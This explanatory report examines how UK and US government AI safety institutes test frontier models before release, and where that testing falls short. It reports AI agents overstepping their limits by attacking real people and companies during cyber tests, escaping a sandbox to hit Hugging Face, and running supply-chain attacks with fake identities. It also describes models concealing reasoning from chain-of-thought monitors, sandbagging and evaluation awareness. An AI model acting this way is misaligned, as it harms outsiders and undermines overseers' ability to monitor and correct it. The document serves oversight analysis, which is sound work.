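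**Biological and chemical** tests have to be indirect, because a direct test would involve the model helping to make a real weapon. Testers ask the model about laboratory problems, give it research tasks, or compare people who have its help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. OpenAI, for example, gave Astra 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. The questions came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Astra scored 56%, while virologists had averaged 22%. This is strong evidence that Astra can diagnose a laboratory problem on paper, but it doesn't directly measure whether a beginner with Astra could carry out the work. Studies with volunteers measure this more directly, but they are slow.

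**Autonomy** tests measure what a model can do over many steps without human guidance, and whether it stays within its instructions. In 2025 AISI released RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself. In other tests, testers place a model in a simulated office or software project and record how often it does something it shouldn't.

In tests of **safeguards**, experts or automated attackers try to get help that the model is supposed to refuse. Good safeguards block harmful requests without blocking harmless ones. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 83% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95% of harmless requests, down from 99%. A test can also produce a working method of attack. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for creating "universal" jailbreaks, which work across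 many requests, against the best-defended systems.

### Scoring and reporting

Tasks that ask a model to find a hidden flag are simple to score, because the model either finds it or doesn't. For open-ended answers, experts write a marking guide and another AI model applies it. AISI checks that model's marks against those of human experts. AISI can give partial credit for an unfinished task, to see how close a model is to a dangerous ability. It then compares the results with those of people or earlier models.

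AISI aims to report to developers before release so they have time to fix problems. It tries to explain what went wrong without revealing its full methods. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell companies about findings that might affect national security.

The findings also go to other officials, and in the United States some of those officials take part in the tests. In Britain, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on cyber defence. The centre can use a result to warn organisations about stronger attacks even if the developer changes nothing.

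### The joint tests of 2024

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them. According to AISI, they published two joint pre-deployment evaluations that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both companies consented to the tests. The institutes still work together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

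### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public because it considered the model too powerful. AISI therefore needed the company's permission to test it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published that month, doesn't give the date or terms of AISI's access.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

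The model failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary computer systems, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment. AISI's ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had a way in, and left open whether it could beat good defences.

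Anthropic had held Mythos back because it already knew the model was unusually good at hacking. AISI added an independent measurement, on a range it had built and already used to test other companies' models. Testing on the same range lets a government compare developers on the same scale, which is harder with each company's own figures.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts is a small number, so luck may explain some of the improvement on The Last Ones. Still, officials who had seen only the April version would have believed that the model could not finish Cooling Tower.

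In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten AISI's hardest range, according to SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* news page.

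### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

Readers can compare AISI's findings on Astra with what OpenAI had already published. On 1 September, two days before release, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one test that gave models a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did.

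One of OpenAI's safeguards was a monitor that reads Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. AISI examined how well such a monitor could work, and OpenAI included the results in the system card on release day. AISI had evidently seen some of the raw reasoning, because it found the style compressed and some phrases unclear, though it could generally follow the reasoning.

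AISI also measured how much Astra can work out without writing any reasoning down. About half the time, it could solve competition mathematics problems that take people around 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. In another test, Astra followed instructions about what its written reasoning should look like 93% of the time, up from 48% for Sol. A model with both skills might be able to plan something harmful while its written reasoning looked innocent.

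AISI didn't show that Astra escapes monitoring. It had limited time and didn't finish testing Astra as an agent, the setting where a monitor would matter most.

In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI had presented the monitor as a protection without mentioning any of this. But the company's own tests, reported in the same system card as AISI's, also showed that Astra had become harder to monitor. So AISI partly confirmed something OpenAI knew and was about to publish. AISI also noticed that the summaries of Astra's reasoning that OpenAI provides to users were often missing, in up to 80% of cases in long cyber simulations. It had planned to rely on such summaries to monitor its own cyber tests.

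AISI's other main finding, reported on 28 September, was that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. The security company Socket pointed out that OpenAI's system card described independent tests in which Astra attacked simulated software maintainers and created fake identities, but that the launch announcement omitted these findings (Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*).

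The two tests put Astra in different situations, so this result doesn't contradict OpenAI's. But it suggests that Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's test didn't carry over to AISI's, and a government relying on the announcement alone would have had too favourable an impression of Astra.

### What developers changed

The clearest evidence of changes comes from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes non-public tools and details of their safeguards and worked with them to find and fix weaknesses, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. AISI said this deeper access improved its evaluations. Its post didn't list the fixes but referred readers to the companies' accounts of the work.

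It's harder to link changes in models to the 2026 tests. AISI's report on Mythos Preview describes no change to the model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, but it attributed the delay to its own assessment of the model and an earlier incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI's summary of AISI's monitoring tests mentions no resulting fix, even for the missing summaries, and OpenAI released Astra the day it published that summary.

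Developers may make changes that they don't publicise, or fix a problem before anyone writes it up. It is easier to strengthen a weak safeguard than to remove a general ability. A company can block a jailbreak by adjusting a filter, but it can't easily remove a model's skill at hacking without making the model worse at ordinary programming. If testers find that kind of skill, the most useful response may be to delay the release or limit who gets the model.

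## How far can the test results be trusted?

Tests can rarely show that a model lacks an ability. A model that breaks into a test network even once has the ability to do so, but one that fails ten times may have failed because testers stopped the runs too early, wrote poor prompts or worked with an unfinished version of the model.

Successes need checking too, because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut hasn't shown the skill that the test was for. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can usually catch cheating by reading the record of the run, but they have no record of what a model would have done with more time or better tools.

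### Too little computing time

In a July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, AISI measured how much test scores changed when it raised the usual token caps.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the briefing, reports tests of six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five public sets of tasks. Each model tried each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without. The paper also uses AISI's existing data on ten models attempting 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and on five models attempting The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with a cap of 100 million.

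In the cyber suite, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. All ten models were still improving at 50 million, so even that cap didn't reveal the most they could do. The results on the public tests varied much more:

| Test | Usual cap (tokens) | Raised cap (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points, except HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
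| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on the test's own scale |

Raising the cap on computing time improved scores on the two software tests only a little because their usual caps were already high. HealthBench scores barely rose, even though its usual cap was very low. AISI thinks extra computing time helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. If so, hacking is one of the areas where results from tests with a low cap are most misleading.

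A fixed cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first, including the multi-stage attacks that governments worry about. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 cyber and software tasks with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took an AI agent thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, while a week's work would take billions. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

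AISI also estimates the length, in skilled human time, of the longest cyber tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI's earlier estimate that the length doubles every 4.7 months came from tests at the lower cap. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher cap, so each doubling took a little under two-thirds as long. Officials who planned around the lower-cap trend would have expected more time to prepare than they had.

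The right token cap depends partly on whom the government fears. A result at 100 million tokens is relevant to a well-funded state, while a result at 1 million may be more relevant to a petty criminal. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want testers to publish the whole curve of performance against computing time. AISI now tests at several caps and is trying to predict the results of longer runs from shorter ones.

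### Weak elicitation

Computing time is only one part of elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so their scores are also a lower bound. Just letting a model submit more than one answer raised success by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added about 9 points without feedback and 25 with it. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, so a cyber test without feedback may be harder than a real attack.

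Generous testing can also exaggerate a model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests. This matters in fields such as biology, where a beginner might be unable to tell which of a model's several answers was right.

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A deliberate failure can look just like an ordinary one, so testers need methods for detecting sandbagging. In late 2025, AISI published a study of ten such methods.

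### Short access windows and rare behaviour

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from alignment tests, which measure whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. Testers may need many runs to catch misbehaviour, because a model can behave well 99 times and badly once.

Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of runs. The chance that a single run doesn't show it is 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all fail to show it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. So the chance of seeing it at least once is:

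**1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

If a behaviour appears in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 43 runs is 1 − 0.99^43, or about 35%. With 300 runs, the chance is about 95%. A clean result from 43 runs is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even a behaviour that appears in almost 7% of runs has a 5% chance of not appearing in 43 runs.

This is a serious problem when access is short. If each run took a day and testers could carry out ten at once, 300 runs would take 30 days, the longest period that the American framework of June 2026 allows. In five days they could complete only 50 runs, with about a 40% chance of seeing the 1% behaviour. If the model used 100 million tokens per run, 300 runs would use 30 billion. Testers with a short window or a small budget therefore have to choose between long runs, which bring out more ability, and many runs, which catch rare behaviour.

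If customers gave the same model a million similar tasks after its release, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of tasks would appear about 10,000 times.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, and often they aren't. Repeated attempts at one challenge test much the same situation, so a model that behaves well in all 300 attempts may still behave badly in the next challenge.

A short review can miss a model's most concerning behaviours. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider use by its own staff, and those behaviours emerged only in that later use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The think tank concluded that testing before deployment is still necessary but can't be the main means of control, and it wanted more emphasis on staged release and live monitoring.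 Anthropic had full access to its own model, so an outside tester with a similarly short window would probably not have done better.

### A version that differs from the released one

Developers often keep working on a model after they hand it over. AISI's April report on Mythos Preview was already out of date by May 2026, when AISI tested a newer version.

A test of one model can also mislead officials about another with different safeguards. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers (automatic filters) built into its generally available counterpart, Fable 5. A test of Mythos 5 might be a fair guide to what an invited security firm could do, but it would overstate what an ordinary Fable 5 customer could do. Officials need to know which version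 the institute tested, which safeguards were on and who will receive that version with those safeguards.

### The testing incident of July and August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations, a dangerous behaviour that nobody had been looking for. AISI was using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It disclosed the incident in August.

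On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The staff running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had targeted a real open-source software project. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, then reviewed them all with automated scans and expert readers. The counts below combine AISI's figures with those in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

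| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 21% of its runs, so AISI was very likely to see the behaviour at least once. Sol did so in only one run. If its true rate was 1 in 35, there was about a 36% chance that another 35 runs would not have shown the behaviour at all. The other five models averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved 10% of the time would still have a 39% chance of showing no misbehaviour in nine runs. AISI had good evidence about Mythos 5 but very little about those five.

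Even these calculations treat the runs as independent, but they weren't entirely. Some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

AISI responded quickly, but the way it discovered the behaviour is less reassuring. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI found it through general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran. If the agent hadn't caused unusual network traffic, AISI might have recorded only whether it solved the challenge. iTnews reported that AISI later scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it could have missed.

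AISI accepted part of the responsibility because it had chosen the permissive conditions and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But the set-up doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had the right instructions and still went beyond them. The incident is good evidence that these models could act this way, but weak evidence of how often they would in ordinary use.

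AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could not resume most testing until around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause interrupted the government's supply of new knowledge. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability it had rated "Critical", during the pause.

### The October investigations

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. They had already shared and discussed their findings and agreed that a few researchers on each side could study the unredacted transcripts while a larger group saw redacted ones. AISI also arranged to share the transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

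Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered its model's behaviour severe. AISI's team tried to work out why the model had behaved that way by recreating the situation in a simulation with no internet access (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the target.

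As the evidence mounted, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They acknowledged that an instruction in a summary may carry less weight than one from a user, but the gap between the model's answers and its actions is striking. Six of the seven models in this experiment often continued even when they answered that doing so would hurt someone. Testers who only asked the models about right and wrong would have judged them much more favorably.

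Järviniemi and colleagues thought Mythos 5 was engaging in a form of "motivated reasoning". It often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its target was simulated, but never clearly invalid reasons for concluding that it was real. They suspected that its training had favoured finishing tasks. However, they relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its choices.

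### Models that suspect a test

The same team then measured how common the behaviour was by testing eight models in 100 simulated cyber scenarios and recording how often each carried an unsanctioned attack through to its final stage. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The newer Anthropic models had much lower rates, with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5.

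This apparent rapid progress in alignment may simply reflect the newer models being better at recognising a test. The possibility of being in an alignment evaluation came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but far more often in those of the newer Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from the models suspecting a test.

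A model can also suspect that nothing around it is real, which might make it behave worse than it would outside a test. In 89% of runs, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% could be too high. AISI still recommends treating such misbehaviour as important evidence. Models sometimes make the same claim in real use, as Mythos 5 wrongly did in July.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' results, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in the training explanation, though that doesn't make it wrong. But its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

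Anthropic found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint seems reasonable, since a reader can't correct a safety score for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

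### Would a developer's report have been enough?

Anthropic could not have reported AISI's July runs by itself, because they took place on AISI's systems. But it did find the same kind of behaviour in its own tests. On 30 July, days before AISI's disclosure, Anthropic described three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber evaluations.

But that first account was incomplete. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. It found those transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

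A report from Anthropic would probably have revealed the general problem, but late and without one of the four cases. There is no sign that the company was hiding anything, and it disclosed its mistake. But it was unaware of the fourth incident for about seven months, and a duty to report what it knew would not have changed that. It found the missing transcripts while preparing to allow an outside review.

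Better automatic monitoring might not have solved the problem either. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports pre-deployment tests showing that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are getting weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's offline monitor would probably not have flagged one of the company's own incidents, involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. AISI contributed by putting the model in a different situation, counting how often it misbehaved and questioning the favourable explanation for its successors' better scores.

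AISI's tests alone wouldn't have been enough, though. They found none of Anthropic's four incidents, all of which happened in evaluations built by one of the company's partners.

### How independent are the testers?

AISI depends on the companies it examines for access to closed models and for help switching off safeguards. A harsh report could make the next request harder, and staff might soften their wording without anyone asking them to.

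AISI also does research with the companies whose models it tests. It expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a new research memorandum in December 2025, and it has studied data poisoning with Anthropic. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers and would work with them on technical standards. That fits its remit, but it also means that AISI helps to shape practices at the companies it tests. CAISI has a similar conflict, because it must also defend American industry against foreign regulation.

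People who move between the institutes and the companies are another concern. AISI announced in February 2024 that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It needs such people because few others know how developers build and test these models. But a former employee may be inclined to trust old colleagues, and a tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. Waiting periods and rules on shareholdings would reduce the risk, though they might also put off people the government badly needs.

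AISI's record gives some reason to trust its results. It published unflattering findings about OpenAI's Astra in September and Anthropic's Mythos 5 in October, and it was open about its own mistakes. It was still reporting on pre-deployment tests in December, so it evidently hadn't lost all its access because of the criticism. However, outsiders don't know whether AISI has left out or toned down other findings.

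The best reply to these doubts is that government testers, unlike the companies, can compare models from rival developers on the same private tests and draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks. This is a strong argument for government testing of chemical, biological and cyber abilities.

The case for trusting the institutes' tests is weaker for alignment, because secret knowledge of weapons doesn't help anyone predict whether a model will stay within its instructions. The developer holds the most useful private information about that. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confirm their suspicion about Mythos 5's training because they lacked information about how Anthropic had done it.

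## Which dangerous capabilities can the institutes fail to hear about?

However good their tests are, AISI and CAISI can miss a dangerous ability because a company uses the model only for its own work, has no agreement with them, or discovers the ability long before it offers the model for testing. They can also receive a model but not test it for the danger it poses. Most of these gaps have occurred, but outsiders can't tell how common they are because neither government publishes the necessary figures.

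### Forty evaluations out of how many?

The most useful public figure is CAISI's count of "more than 40" completed evaluations, which NIST announced on 5 May 2026. Outsiders can't calculate coverage from it, because NIST didn't say how many models deserved a test before release or how many of those CAISI tested in time. The count also includes assessments made after release, and several evaluations may concern the same model.

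The announcement is consistent with very different levels of pre-release coverage. Suppose 50 models should have been tested. If CAISI examined 40 different ones before release, it covered 80% of them. But if half of its evaluations came after release and the other half involved only 15 different models, it covered 30%.

It isn't clear which models belong in the total. The 2024 agreements refer to "major new models" without defining them. The unpublished federal framework of August 2026 applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that developers and the White House might interpret "state of the art" differently. A developer in doubt can ask officials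 whether its model qualifies, but *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy) points out that asking is also voluntary. The government may therefore not have a full list of qualifying models.

Counting only publicly available models would be easier, but the developer of a public model may be unknown. A model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, before any developer had publicly claimed it. The Chinese developer Z.ai later confirmed that it was a version of its GLM-5.3 model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

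The count included some unreleased models, which is some evidence on the other side. One of them may have been Mythos Preview. But NIST didn't say how many unreleased models CAISI had tested, or whether any developer had shown CAISI a model the developer planned to keep in-house permanently.

A high coverage rate wouldn't necessarily be reassuring, because the most important model could be among those left untested. For example, CAISI could test 49 of 50 models and miss the one that was best at hacking.

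### The UK government's answer of January 2026

Britain hasn't published a comparable count. On 2 January 2026, a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to its Gemini 3 model, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI would aim to publish results where it could (Parallel Parliament reproduces the exchange).

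The question named four companies and concerned models they had already released, so four yes-or-no answers would have been enough to give a coverage rate for the leading developers. Without them, outsiders have to rely on what AISI chooses to publish. If AISI has published nothing about a company's model, the company may have refused access, AISI may have been too busy to test the model, or it may have tested the model and kept the results private. Parliament would want to respond differently in each case, since a refusal might be a reason to legislate, while a shortage of testers would be a reason to spend more money.

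The government's reasons have some merit. Publicly naming a company that had refused could spoil AISI's chances of persuading it, and confirming a test of an unannounced model would reveal a commercial secret. But the second reason hardly applies to a model already on sale, and ministers could have protected individual companies by giving only a total, such as six of the past year's nine major releases. AISI has since published results for OpenAI and Anthropic models, so those two companies evidently cooperate, but the government's answer doesn't show whether xAI and Meta do.

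### Models used only inside a company

Developers use new models before releasing them to the public. Their staff may use a model for months to write software and do research. If the developer never releases the model, a system of pre-release testing may never apply to it.

The American framework can fail to cover a model that stays inside the company, because its 30 days of access are counted back from release to trusted partners, and such a model is never released to them.

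In August, officials encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release, rather than early versions, Axios reported. This is a sensible way to avoid testing a version that customers will never see, but it may have widened the gap between when a company starts using a model and when officials learn what it can do. If a company finished training a model in March, used it internally from then on and offered it to the government in September, the gap would be six months.

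Outsiders can be harmed during those months. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, cited a Hugging Face analysis that counted 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI publicly confirmed the attack on 21 July and added about a week later that the models had targeted three other companies, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). A government test timed to a product launch offers no protection against an accident during the developer's own testing.

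### Jumps during training and after release

An ability can appear quickly, and without the huge new training run an outsider might watch for. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said the two share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Z.ai advertised "emergent cyber capabilities" in its announcement, and it considered the new model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

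American companies also learn about such jumps before the public does. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" hacking ability only two days before release. The date the company first told AISI or CAISI isn't public, so officials may have had weeks of warning or very little.

Improvements after release are harder to track because there may be no obvious moment to test again. CAISI can reassess a model when its developer announces a new version, but users can also make an unchanged model more capable by giving it better tools or more computing time. Over time, launch-day results can therefore come to underestimate what the model can do.

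Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. They might make it better at hacking and tell no one, or share the improved copy with a few associates. The institutes would not learn of this from an agreement with the original developer or from testing the original weights.

### Developers with no agreement

CAISI's five agreements cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the three American companies that the Center for American Progress lists as having a clear lead. CAISI has announced no agreement with Meta or Nvidia, which the think tank also counts among the American companies developing frontier models. Both reportedly attended the White House meeting on the framework on 4 August, but attending doesn't give the government access to their models.

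An agreement with CAISI doesn't bring a company under the newer framework. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, might not have to submit models. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems also seemed likely to be left out, and those that officials hadn't invited to the August meeting didn't know what the framework contained.

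The institutes' small staffs can't test every model, so it makes sense to start with the few companies that usually build the most capable ones. But a company outside that group may be behind on average and still be ahead in one field. Officials would need some information about that company's models to know whether to ask for a test, and they have no regular way to get it without an agreement.

Chinese developers have even less reason to take part. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the US government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". CAISI can test a Chinese model once its weights are public. If DeepSeek or Moonshot kept a stronger model for its own use, CAISI could not test it, and officials would have to depend on intelligence agencies to find out about it.

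### The American exemption for open-weight models

At the meeting on 4 August 2026, White House officials told companies that the framework would exclude open-weight models. According to Axios, the text also states that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them. TechCentral.ie wrote that the exemption was probably meant to help American companies compete with China, whose developers publish many of the leading open models.

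There is also a technical argument for focusing pre-release testing on closed models. CAISI can test an open model after release without permission, and open models have tended to trail the best closed ones. When they do, officials who test the closed models learn months in advance what open models will be able to do.

But the argument is weak for the most capable open models, because a test after release comes too late to prevent anything. If officials find a serious danger in a closed model, its developer can add a filter or withdraw the model, but people already have copies of an open one. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) makes this point and adds that users can change or remove the safeguards. Testing before release is therefore worth more for a powerful open model than for an equally powerful closed one, yet the framework provides for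 it only with closed models.

According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the same meeting that they were already considering whether to end the exemption for open models. By 13 August, a White House official had told WIRED that open models matching Anthropic's Mythos-class models or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 would probably be included within months. WIRED's report, as summarised in ifeng's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), described a commercial worry as well as a security one. If only closed models could get the government's approval, customers might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper, and American companies might stop developing them. Some officials also feared that up to 30 days of testing would slow developers down.

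Open models are exempt according to the last public account of the rules, and the White House had not announced any change by early December. Because the framework's text is secret, though, officials could have added open models without announcing it. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered by the framework among the things outsiders didn't know. A developer could also have submitted an open model voluntarily, or shown one to CAISI under a separate agreement.

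### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published far more about Chinese models than about American ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, according to NIST. Recent entries in NIST's news list name DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which CAISI tested without their developers' consent, but no model from an American developer. The public can therefore see very little of the testing that developers do consent to.

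These tests can be quick. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI evaluated it that month, finding it the most capable Chinese model at its release (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it was about eight months behind the best American models (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*).

The eight-month figure is an average over several kinds of task, so it is a poor guide to how long officials have to prepare for any one danger. GLM-5.2, released in June, was roughly level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of about six months. By August, Axios was reporting that Chinese open models were closing in on American ones at finding and exploiting security flaws. If Chinese developers are catching up faster in hacking than in other fields, an overall comparison will overstate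 the warning time for hacking.

GLM-5.2 also shows how long a test without early access can take. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, according to Tabbit (2026). People could therefore use the model for 22 days before CAISI finished and 31 days before the public saw the results. Z.ai announced the stronger GLM-5.3 four weeks later.

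CAISI's findings were still useful. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build software attacks as an agent, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models tested alongside it. It seemed better than other Chinese models at resisting jailbreaks and hijacking attempts. But NIST (2026) cautioned that people who run an open model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards perform in a test. Officials should therefore give more weight to an open model's capabilities than to its refusals.

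There was time to test GLM-5.3 before its weights became public, because Z.ai delayed the release for two weeks while it evaluated the model with vetted security partners. Z.ai chose the length of the delay and was free to publish at once. CAISI has no right to download an open model before the public can.

### Dangers outside the tests

An institute with full access to a model may still not look for the ability that matters. The June order covers only hacking, which leaves biological and chemical dangers to CAISI's agreements. Axios' account of the August framework mentions "national security risks", which might include biological weapons, but it is hard to know without a clear definition.

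Some dangers fit neither the order nor CAISI's focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Center for American Progress uses the categories in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which are deliberate misuse, malfunctions such as loss of human control, and "systemic" risks such as mass job losses. Governments designed the institutes mainly to address misuse, although AISI also does much work on loss of control. A model's effect on employment would be hard for anyone to measure before release, and economists are probably better placed than security testers to study it afterwards.

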